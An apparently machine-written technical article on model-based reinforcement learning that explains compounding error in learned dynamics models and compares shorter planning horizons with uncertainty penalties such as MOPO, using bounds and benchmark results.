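# Uncertainty Penalties and Shorter Planning Horizons as Responses to Model Error

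## Learned models and how their errors grow over long predictions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act so as to collect a numerical reward. Some agents first learn a model that predicts what each action will lead to, then use it to plan ahead. The model always contains some error, which usually matters more the further ahead the model predicts. A designer can respond by shortening the planning horizon, so that the agent looks less far ahead. Another option is to let the agent keep looking far ahead but add an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the score of any plan that passes through situations where the model's predictions are uncertain.

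### States, rewards and values

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to hop forward without falling over. Formally, the task is a Markov decision process, with a set of states (the positions and speeds of the robot's joints), a set of actions (the forces its motors apply), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward at every step that is larger the faster Hopper moves forward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

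The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps counts as 0.86 today, and one that arrives in 200 steps counts as 0.13. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the chance that everything ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it had about 100 steps left, and one with γ = 0.95 as if it had about 20. The planning horizon is how far ahead consequences affect the agent's choice. A designer can set it through γ or by limiting the number of steps.

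A value function V gives the return that a policy can expect from each state. A Hopper tipping forward at speed may be earning a high reward at this moment while its state has a low value, because it is about to fall. Values obey a recursion:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Most learning algorithms turn this into a training target. They take the reward for one step, add the discounted current estimate of the next state's value, and move the estimate for the earlier state toward the total. This is bootstrapping. It spares the agent from waiting until the end of an episode to learn anything, but it also lets a mistake in one estimate leak into the estimates for all the states that lead there.

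### Learning from a fixed dataset

An ordinary reinforcement learner acts, sees what happens and corrects itself. In offline reinforcement learning, surveyed by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has only a dataset collected earlier and does not interact with the environment until training is over. This is useful in medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous, and in robotics, where it is expensive. The central difficulty is distributional shift. To improve on the behaviour in the data, a policy must act differently, which takes it to states and actions that the data barely cover.

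Suppose a learned model of Hopper wrongly predicts that a violent forward lunge ends in a clean landing. An online agent will try the lunge, fall, and add the fall to its data, which can then correct the model. An offline agent collects no new data, so the error goes uncorrected until deployment. For this reason, researchers have studied defences against model error most closely in the offline setting.

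Many of their results use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets, typically of about a million steps each, with simulators for testing the finished policies. Three simulated robots appear often: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running creature. Each robot has several kinds of data. The "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a partly trained one. The "medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while the medium policy was being trained, and the "medium-expert" data mix expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts.

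D4RL reports a normalized score:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah the two reference returns are about −280 and 12,135, so a score of 50 means a return of about 5,927. Scores above 100 are possible. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reports its results this way. The score adds up rewards without any discount, so an agent that plans five steps ahead is still scored on the whole episode, which can last 1,000 steps. The datasets have gone through several releases, which can complicate comparisons between papers. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that one competing method's published scores came from a later release with better-performing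 data, which makes a direct comparison doubtful.

### Dynamics models and ensembles

A learned dynamics model is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. It is trained by supervised learning on the recorded transitions. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with a new action produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps that the agent can use to plan or to train its policy. Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the environment does.

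A model may be useful even when no new data will arrive. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran a model-based method built for online learning, unmodified, on two offline tasks, and it did far better than a strong model-free method. They attribute this to the model, which learns something from every recorded transition, including those with no reward, and can apply that knowledge to states outside the data.

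In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself. If Hopper lands on loose gravel, its foot may slip or hold, and more data won't make the outcome predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as when the robot has never landed at a particular angle before, and it vanishes as data accumulate. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates where the model is likely to be wrong, because a model that correctly gives the foot even odds of slipping on the gravel is making no error.

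A single network can learn to output a spread as well as a prediction, and this captures the randomness reasonably well. It is a poor guide to missing data, however. Chua and colleagues note that far from the training data the predicted spread can take arbitrary values. Their remedy is an ensemble. They train several networks (five were enough in their experiments), each on its own random resample of the dataset. Where data are plentiful the networks have all learned the same thing. Where data are scarce, little constrains them and they tend to drift apart. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple measure of this ensemble disagreement:

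u(s, a) = average over the M networks of ‖ fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a) ‖²

where fₘ is one network's prediction and μ is the mean of them all. Disagreement is only a stand-in for model error, which nobody can compute without the real environment. In particular, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and then u is small exactly where it should be large.

### How errors build up

A one-step model is trained only on real states. In a rollout, the first input is a real state, but from the second step on, the inputs are the model's own predictions, which *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) calls "fake inputs".

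If each predicted step has a 2% chance of leaving the true path, the chance that a prediction has left it within n steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18% for 10 steps, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. This assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that a prediction never returns to the path after leaving it. The second assumption is too pessimistic for some systems, since Lu and colleagues found that errors often come in spikes from which a rollout can recover.

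Counting departures leaves out how far the prediction strays. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the environment stretches any existing gap between two states by a factor of at most L. Then the gap after H steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

Put ε = 0.01 and H = 50. If L is 1.1, the bound comes to about 11.6. If L is exactly 1, it is 0.5. If L is 0.9, it stays below 0.1 however long the rollout runs. The one-step error is the same in all three cases, and the hundredfold difference comes from the environment. (The bound also flatters the model a little, because it holds ε fixed even after the rollout has wandered away from the training data.)

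Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found much the same pattern in experiments. They built simple systems whose stability they could adjust, trained networks on each, and measured the error at each step. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. As the systems approached instability it grew quickly, and beyond that point it grew too fast for them to compute. The system's dynamics mattered more than how they built or trained the model. So only some environments fit the usual warning, repeated in the survey *World Models* (2026), that even a 1% error per step can end in dramatic divergence. Hopper is probably closer to the unstable systems, since a small lean becomes a large one when a robot balances on one leg.

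In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of hopping in the Hopper environment and replayed the same actions through their learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread apart over time, and the regular up-and-down motion gradually disappeared. When they trained policies on rollouts of different lengths, 200-step rollouts were still usable but gave worse results than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

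Janner and colleagues also bound how far the return under the model can exceed the true return. The bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is effectively the number of steps that count toward the agent's return. It grows with the square because the model can err at roughly that many steps, and each error can distort the predicted reward for up to that many later steps. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the squared term by 25. This is a worst-case bound, and they call their analysis overly pessimistic, but it explains why the same model can overestimate returns more when the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

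Better models predict further ahead before their errors become severe. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals, substantially reduces compounding error. Its main experiments also use ensembles of 100 networks, where five had been common. Robotics researchers now often train "world models" that predict a compressed version of what a camera sees. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), an existing world model began to deviate badly around step 50 on several robot-arm recordings. By step 100, its predictions were severely corrupted on all three long tasks shown, while those of a model trained with a new method degraded less. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence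 Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, still lists compounding error among the field's open challenges.

### Model exploitation

Even if a model's errors are as often favourable as unfavourable, they do not cancel out, because the agent uses the predictions to choose its plan. Suppose there are 100 plans, each with a true return of 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average across all the plans, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 12.5 on average, and then receives 10. With 1,000 plans, the highest estimate rises to about 13.2 and the agent still receives 10, so the larger search only increases the overestimate.

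This is called model exploitation, which means choosing a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well. It happens because any procedure that maximizes predicted return will favour errors that raise the prediction. The clean landing that the model wrongly predicts after Hopper lunges is the kind of error such a search finds. Longer horizons make exploitation worse because there are more steps where errors can occur and more plans to search. Even with only two possible actions per step, there are 32 five-step plans and about a quadrillion 50-step plans.

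Lu and colleagues measure exploitation by training policies inside a model with no safeguard and comparing the return the model predicts with the return in the real simulator. They label a policy "exploitative" if the model's prediction is much too high. Exploitation is not inevitable, though. Janner and colleagues found that when they trained on short rollouts, predicted and real returns on Hopper agreed closely, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. However, their agent was learning online, so new data could correct the model.

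### Two responses

Write r̂ₜ for the reward that the model predicts t steps ahead. An agent with a shorter planning horizon chooses the plan that maximizes

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ₕ₋₁, with a small H

or it keeps the full sum and uses a lower γ. Ending the sum at step H is truncation. Many methods then add a terminal value, a single number that stands for everything after the cut.

An agent with an uncertainty penalty keeps the long sum and changes what goes into it:

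(r̂₀ − λu₀) + γ(r̂₁ − λu₁) + γ²(r̂₂ − λu₂) + …

Here uₜ is the estimated uncertainty at step t, such as ensemble disagreement, and λ is a weight the designer picks. This is a form of pessimism, meaning the agent compares plans by a deliberately low estimate of their return.

A step limit needs no uncertainty estimate, but it discards step 40 even if the model is reliable there. If a lunge now means a fall at step 40, a five-step plan can account for the fall only through its terminal value. A penalized plan can include the fall directly if the model predicts it, but it depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate u. Where u is too low, the agent is as exposed to model exploitation as it was without the penalty, and where u is too high, the agent gives up good plans unnecessarily.

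The choice between an uncertainty penalty and a shorter planning horizon therefore depends on which one lets the agent consider distant consequences without becoming overconfident about them, and which one works better when the uncertainty estimates are wrong.

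## Planning over a shorter horizon

Researchers use "a shorter horizon" to mean three changes to a planning agent. They can lower the discount factor it plans with, cut off its plans after a fixed number of steps and ignore all later rewards, or cut off the plans and add a learned terminal value to estimate those rewards. Each change makes the agent less dependent on long predictions, but they treat distant consequences very differently.

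### What happens to consequences beyond the cut

Suppose Hopper earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. A lunge would earn it an extra 2 now but make it fall at step 40 and earn nothing from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards lost to the fall are worth 0.99⁴⁰/(1 − 0.99), or about 67, far more than the 2 it gains.

A designer who lowers the discount factor usually does so only for planning. The evaluation discount factor, which defines good performance, stays at 0.99, while the agent plans with a lower guidance discount factor, say 0.9. Later consequences then fade quickly, though they never disappear completely. The fall now reduces the planned return by only 0.9⁴⁰/(1 − 0.9), about 0.15, so the agent lunges. The fading is worst in tasks where the only reward comes at a distant goal. With a guidance discount factor of 0.9, a reward 200 steps away keeps less than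 a billionth of its value, so a tiny error in the nearer predictions can outweigh it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules out lowering the discount factor for such tasks.

An agent that looks five steps ahead and counts nothing beyond them gives the fall no weight at first. Such agents normally make a new plan after every step, so this one would start to consider the fall around step 35, when it may be too late to recover. They also miss distant benefits. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead and therefore never puts resources into anything that takes more than N steps to produce a benefit.

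With a terminal value, the agent adds γᴴV̂(ŝₕ) to the sum of its H predicted rewards, where ŝₕ is the last predicted state and V̂ is a learned value function. Five steps after the lunge, Hopper is in a state worth about 70 less than if it had not lunged. If V̂ is accurate, the agent counts the full loss of 67 against the lunge without predicting the fall. If V̂ does not reflect the danger, the agent lunges, just as it would with no terminal value.

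The humanoid robot planner in *CarlHOI* (2026), for example, predicts 1.5 seconds ahead. A detour around a wall first takes the robot further from its goal, so it can look like a bad choice over that horizon. The planner therefore adds the average of five learned value estimates for the last predicted state, which can make the detour look worthwhile.

In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of a terminal value on Dreamer, an agent that learns from camera images and trains its policy on predicted rollouts. Dreamer's performance depended much less on rollout length than the performance of a version that counted only the rewards inside the rollout. Dreamer computes the return with the rollout cut at each possible step and takes a weighted average of the results.

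Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, worked out how errors in the model and in the value function combine. They bound the return that an agent loses by planning H steps ahead with both:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) × [ C + εₚ/2 + γᴴεᵥ ]

Here εᵥ is the largest error in V̂, εₚ is the loss from an imperfect search for the best plan, and C is a model-error term that grows with H. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies εᵥ by 198 for a one-step plan, by 39 for five steps and by 3 for fifty. Planning a fixed number of steps and ignoring later rewards is equivalent to setting V̂ to zero everywhere. εᵥ is then as large as the largest true value, which can be as much as 100 with rewards of up to 1 per step.

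Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead helps when the value function is less accurate than the model. However, a designer cannot use their bound to decide how far ahead to plan. If V̂ can be as large as the rewards allow, C grows with H exactly as fast as the factor in front of it shrinks, so model error has the same weight at every H. Longer plans then always give a better bound, no matter how bad the model is (leaving aside the difficulty of searching them).

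### Why a lower discount factor can improve a policy

If the model is exact, planning with a lower discount factor saves computation at best. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explained why it can also produce a better policy when the model comes from limited data. According to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Petrik and Scherrer had found a similar benefit in 2009 when the error came from approximations in the planning method.

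Jiang and colleagues consider an agent that treats its learned model as if it were true and computes the best policy for it under a guidance discount factor γ. Call that policy π̂. Its planning loss is

planning loss = largest value over all states s of | V*(s) − V^π̂(s) |

where V* is the value of the best possible policy. Both values refer to the real environment and use the evaluation discount factor, so the agent gets no credit for doing well by its own short-sighted standard.

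Their explanation rests on counting policies. Fix the states, actions and rewards of a task, but let the transition rule be anything at all. Some policies are optimal under at least one transition rule, and these are the candidates that a planner could end up choosing. Jiang and colleagues prove three things about this set:

- At γ = 0 it contains a single policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties).
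- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that some states offer higher rewards than others.

With 10 states and 2 actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256, out of 1,024 in total.

The proof of the middle claim starts with a policy that is optimal for some transition rule at γ = 0.9. It then slows the environment down so that at each step it stays in its current state with probability 10/11 and otherwise follows the original rule. At γ = 0.99, every policy's value in the slowed environment is exactly ten times its original value. The ranking of policies is unchanged, so the chosen policy is still optimal and also belongs to the larger set.

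The count matters because the learned model's transition rule is partly wrong. At γ = 0, the policy does not depend on the predicted transitions, so errors in them cannot change it, whereas at γ = 0.99, different errors can lead the planner to hundreds of different policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in supervised learning, where a very flexible model fits chance patterns in a small dataset and does badly on new data. Lowering γ restricts the choice of policies much as using a simpler model restricts the choice of curves.

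### The two-term bound

Jiang and colleagues turn the argument into a bound. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has seen n samples of what follows each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ (γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

where γₑ is the evaluation discount factor and |Π| is the number of candidate policies at γ. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the price of model error. It rises with γ, because there are more candidates and because errors affect more future steps, and it falls as data accumulate. A second version of the bound drops the assumption of known rewards and keeps the same two-part form.

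The bound is very loose. With γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the first term is

0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 90

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound allows for a loss of nine-tenths of it before counting model error. This loss of 90 is the total weight of all future rewards at a discount factor of 0.99, which is 100, minus their total weight at 0.9, which is 10. The agent would lose that much only on a task where nearly all the reward lies far ahead and a short-sighted policy misses it.

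Adding the second term makes the bound even looser. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the full bound is about 100 at γ = 0, 207 at γ = 0.9 and 11,700 at γ = 0.99, counting all 1,024 policies as candidates for the two higher values of γ. The bound is lowest at γ = 0, so choosing γ to minimize it would mean ignoring all future rewards.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked this on random problems of the same size. The bound was lowest at γ = 0 below about 50,000 samples and at the full evaluation discount factor above about 900,000. It was lowest at an intermediate value only between those sample sizes. Jiang and colleagues had left open whether the number of candidate policies grows gradually with γ. It did in these problems, so a designer can adjust the discount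 factor to balance planning against protection from overfitting. If the number had jumped from one to hundreds at a single value of γ, the designer would have had to give up almost all of one or the other.

*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) derives a bound that is tighter in some cases. Like the earlier bound, it depends on properties of the true environment, which the agent does not know, so it mainly helps in deciding whether to raise or lower the discount factor.

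### The experiments

The evidence that a lower discount factor helps comes from experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories. Each trajectory consisted of ten random actions, so the smallest datasets held 50 transitions to cover 20 state-action pairs. They fitted a model to each dataset, planned with guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured the loss in the real problem at an evaluation discount factor of 0.99.

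The loss was U-shaped in the discount factor. Very low values did badly because the planner ignored the future, very high ones did badly because it relied too much on a faulty model, and the best value lay in between. With more data, the loss fell and the best discount factor rose. Averaged over all the problems, the best value stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories, which corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly three steps. The best discount factor also tended to rise with more data in almost every individual problem.

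A related experiment shows the overfitting directly. As Jiang and colleagues raised γ, the chosen policy's return kept improving in the learned model, but in the real environment it improved at first and then got worse. An agent that judged its plans by the model alone would always have picked the longest horizon.

They found the same pattern when the planner looked a fixed number of steps ahead. They tested UCT, a planning method that samples possible futures from a simulator and builds them into a tree, on a standard problem called RockSample. The simulator was accurate, but the planner could draw only a limited number of samples, so its estimates of the future were still rough. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 100,000.

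An offline agent cannot test discount factors in the real environment, so Jiang and colleagues tried choosing one by three-fold cross-validation on the recorded data. They split the transitions into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third. The loss came close to that of the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size, while each fixed value they tried did poorly at some size. However, the scoring model is also fitted to limited data, so it can give a worse policy the higher score.

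Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped loss, then got nearly the same result without changing the discount factor. They planned as if the agent would sometimes act at random, which rules out policies that depend on a precise sequence of actions. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount shrank as the data grew. This suggests that much of the benefit of a shorter horizon comes from restricting the set of policies, and that shortening the horizon is only one way to restrict it.

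In these small problems, each action scatters the agent over random states, which leaves little room for elaborate long-term plans. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* finds that the benefit depends on how evenly the data cover the environment and how quickly the starting state stops affecting later states, and that a low discount factor is harmful in some settings. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a second explanation for the benefit by proving that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to a form of worst-case planning.

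### Short rollouts from recorded states

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced, shortens the model's predictions without changing the discount factor. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every transition in a replay buffer. It trains its model, an ensemble of seven networks, on those transitions. For each real step, it draws 400 states from the buffer and uses the model to predict k steps ahead from each, following its current policy. It then trains the policy and a value function on the predicted transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. Later implementations usually mix in real transitions, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicted transitions often outnumber real ones by a factor of 5 to 20.

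Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts because each one branches off from a state the agent actually visited. They used many short rollouts instead of a few long ones so that the length of the predictions would not depend on the length of the task. Many earlier methods began every rollout at the start of the task, so a model had to predict 800 steps before the agent could practise step 801. Compounding error made this impractical, and researchers often tested such methods on shortened versions of the tasks. With branching, the model can start from a recorded state 800 steps into an episode and predict only the next step.

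Bootstrapping lets the policy account for distant consequences. Suppose again that a lunge makes Hopper fall 40 steps later. Training on rollouts that start just before the fall lowers the value estimates for those states. Rollouts that start slightly earlier end in those states, so the estimates for their starting states fall too. Over many updates, the low estimates spread back to the lunge, although no rollout is anywhere near 40 steps long. However, an error in the learned value at the end of a rollout can inflate the estimates for earlier states.

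The theory behind MBPO gives limited support to short rollouts. Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the real return, in which one penalty shrinks as the rollout length k grows and another increases in proportion to k. With the constants from the proof, the bound is highest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how quickly model error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. If the bound uses a measured growth rate instead of the worst case, the best k is above zero as long as the model is accurate enough. This justifies some use of the model, but the actual rollout lengths came from experiments.

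On Hopper, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps as data accumulated, which matches the pattern Jiang and colleagues found for the discount factor. Using one-step rollouts throughout preserved much of the benefit. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

Later tests on other tasks went much worse. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) applied MBPO to 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots that uses the same physics engine. MBPO never improved on a random policy on several tasks that plain SAC learned. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, looked for the cause using one-step rollouts, so errors could not compound.

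Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found two faults in how MBPO trains its model. A single network learns to predict both the next state and the reward, and where the rewards were numerically small, it largely failed to learn them. On a task in which a humanoid must stand up, it predicted rewards close to zero even for high-reward states. Most of the training data came from the model, so the value function learned to assign little value to any action. MBPO's networks also predict the change in state rather than the next state, which made their predictions much less certain on this task. After both faults were corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed. Variants of MBPO that filter or penalize uncertain predictions had the same faults and needed the same corrections. Shortening a rollout limits how far errors build up, but it can't help if the first prediction is badly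 wrong.

### How far recent planners look ahead

Models have improved since 2019, which might make longer plans worthwhile. *HaM-World* (2026) tests this directly. Its agent learns a compressed model of the environment and replans at every step. It samples 128 sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, adds a learned terminal value, and refines the best sequences over several rounds. It normally looks 6 steps ahead. After training the agent on 100,000 real steps, the researchers froze its networks and varied only how far ahead it looked.

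| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best look-ahead | Return at best | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was worse than at 6, and each decision took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Compounding error is a plausible cause of the worse performance, since the model's prediction error grew 8- to 16-fold between 3 and 20 steps. It grew most on Finger Spin, where the return collapsed.

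It is probably not the only cause, though. When the sequences grew from 6 actions to 20, the planner had a much larger space to search but still sampled only 128 sequences. The model had also trained on sequences of just 8 steps. The test shows that this planner works best with a short look-ahead, but it might do better at 20 steps with a larger search and a model trained for longer predictions.

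Other planners of this type look a similar number of steps ahead. *VIGOR* (2026) uses three steps by default, which it describes as standard practice, and compares this with five and ten on two tasks. Longer plans slowed learning, but training that keeps the model's predictions consistent let the agent learn even with ten steps.

Plans this short depend heavily on the terminal value. HaM-World uses a discount factor of 0.99, so its six predicted rewards carry about 6% of the total weight of all future rewards, and the value function has to account for the other 94%. Even with 20 steps, the predicted rewards would carry only 18%.

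## Penalizing predicted reward by model uncertainty

With an uncertainty penalty, the agent still plans for distant rewards. The best-known method that uses one is MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), which Yu and colleagues built on MBPO. They derived the penalty from a bound on the error in a model's estimate of a policy's return. The derivation shows why the penalized reward has the form r − λu and how large λ would have to be to keep the agent from overestimating returns.

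### From one-step errors to an error in the return

Take a policy π, and write η for its return in the real environment and η̂ for its return in the learned model. To compare the two, Yu and colleagues imagine a series of mixed runs. In run j, the policy acts in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on. Call the expected return of that run Wⱼ. W₀ is then the real return η, and Wⱼ approaches η̂ as j grows, so

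η̂ − η = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Neighbouring runs differ in one transition. At step j, run j+1 still uses the model and run j already uses the real environment. Both continue in the real environment afterwards, so the difference between them depends only on how good a state each one lands in:

Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ × expected value of G(sⱼ, aⱼ)

G(s, a) = average V(s′) if the model picks s′ − average V(s′) if the real environment picks s′

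Here V is the policy's true value function. Adding up all the differences gives the telescoping lemma:

η̂ − η = γ × [ G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + … ]

where Gⱼ is the expected value of G at step j of a rollout in the model.

Suppose Hopper lunges at step 10. The model predicts a 90% chance of a clean landing, but the real chance is 50%. A clean landing is worth 80 and a fall is worth 0, so G is (0.9 − 0.5) × 80 = 32. If the model is right everywhere else and γ is 0.99, it overestimates the return by 0.99¹¹ × 32, or about 28.7.

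The lemma is exact, and every term in it is the error of a single predicted step. Errors can still compound, because an early one can take the rollout to states where the model makes larger errors. But if the agent knew G at every step, it could subtract γG from each predicted reward and recover the true return for a rollout of any length.

### The penalty and its guarantee

The agent doesn't know G, which depends on the real environment and on the policy's true values there. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and

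|G(s, a)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × D(s, a)

where D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. For the lunge, D is 0.4.

This distance can be as large for a small error as for a big one. In a deterministic simulator, if a model predicts that Hopper's foot will land a millimetre from where it does, the model has put all its probability on a state that never occurs, so D is 1, just as it would be for a miss of a metre. A second version of the bound avoids this by assuming that nearby states have similar values. It multiplies the distance between the predicted and actual states by a constant that limits how fast values can change. That assumption usually can't be checked, so Yu and colleagues prefer the total variation version unless the designer knows something about the task.

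Computing either distance would also require the real environment. The theory therefore assumes an "admissible" error estimator, a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than the true distance. The penalized reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ)

for the total variation version. Since λu is at least as large as γG at every step, a policy's penalized return in the model can never exceed its real return. In the lunge example, the penalty is 99 × 0.4 = 39.6, or about 35.8 after discounting to the start. This is more than the overestimate of 28.6, so the penalized return comes out about 7 below the true one.

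MOPO looks for the policy with the highest penalized return. Call it π̂, and write ε(π) for the discounted sum of u over a policy's rollouts in the model. For every policy π,

real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π)

The bound follows because π̂ has the highest penalized return of any policy, and its real return is at least that high. The real return of π̂ is therefore at least the penalized return of any policy π, which is π's return in the model minus λε(π). The model may also have underestimated π's real return by up to λε(π), which is why the bound has a factor of 2.

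The guarantee covers rewards at any point in the future. It compares π̂ with every possible policy, and it is strongest for comparisons with policies that stay where the model is accurate. The policy that collected the data should be one of these, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better. With a perfect model and u equal to zero, MOPO finds the best possible policy.

With γ = 0.99, λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the guarantee is useful only when u is very small. The penalty for a model error of 0.01, which means getting no probability wrong by more than one percentage point, is 0.99 when the largest possible reward is 1. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε(π) is 1 and the guarantee allows a loss of 198 on a task where no policy can earn more than 100. To guarantee a return within 10 of a given policy's, u would have to average about 0.0005 along that policy's rollouts.

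λ is this large because a single wrong transition can forfeit everything that comes after it. At γ = 0.9, λ is only 9 and the same model error costs 0.09. An agent that follows the theory therefore has to be more cautious about each uncertain step the further ahead it looks.

### The practical algorithm

The version of MOPO that Yu and colleagues ran departs from the theory in three ways. First, they tune λ, mostly using 1 or 5. Second, rollouts start from recorded states, as in MBPO, and last one or five steps on the standard benchmark. Third, u is a heuristic that is not guaranteed to be admissible. Each network in the ensemble predicts a spread along with the next state, and u is the largest spread any of them predicts.

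The heuristic measures distance in the units of the robot's state, so a λ of 1 is not simply a penalty 99 times weaker than the theory requires. It also relies on predicted spread, which is meant to measure randomness and is a poor guide to missing data. It may work because these simulators have almost no randomness to capture. A network trained on them learns to predict a wide spread where it fits the data badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes ensemble disagreement as the typical measure in later methods of this type.

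Although MOPO uses short rollouts, its value estimates account for penalized rewards beyond the end of each rollout. It trains its value function on penalized rewards, so bootstrapping carries penalties back to earlier states, just as it carries back low rewards in MBPO.

On the 12 D4RL datasets that Yu and colleagues tested, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO, which has no uncertainty penalty, averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on every dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and a policy trained only to imitate the recorded actions scored 112.

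Yu and colleagues also built two tasks that the agent could solve only by leaving the data. In one, the recordings show HalfCheetah running, and the new reward is for jumping while it runs. In the other, the recordings show Ant running straight ahead, and it must now run at an angle of 30 degrees. They ran MOPO on these tasks and on two ordinary datasets with different penalties, including one equal to the model's true error, which they could compute only because they had the simulator. The average returns were:

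| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

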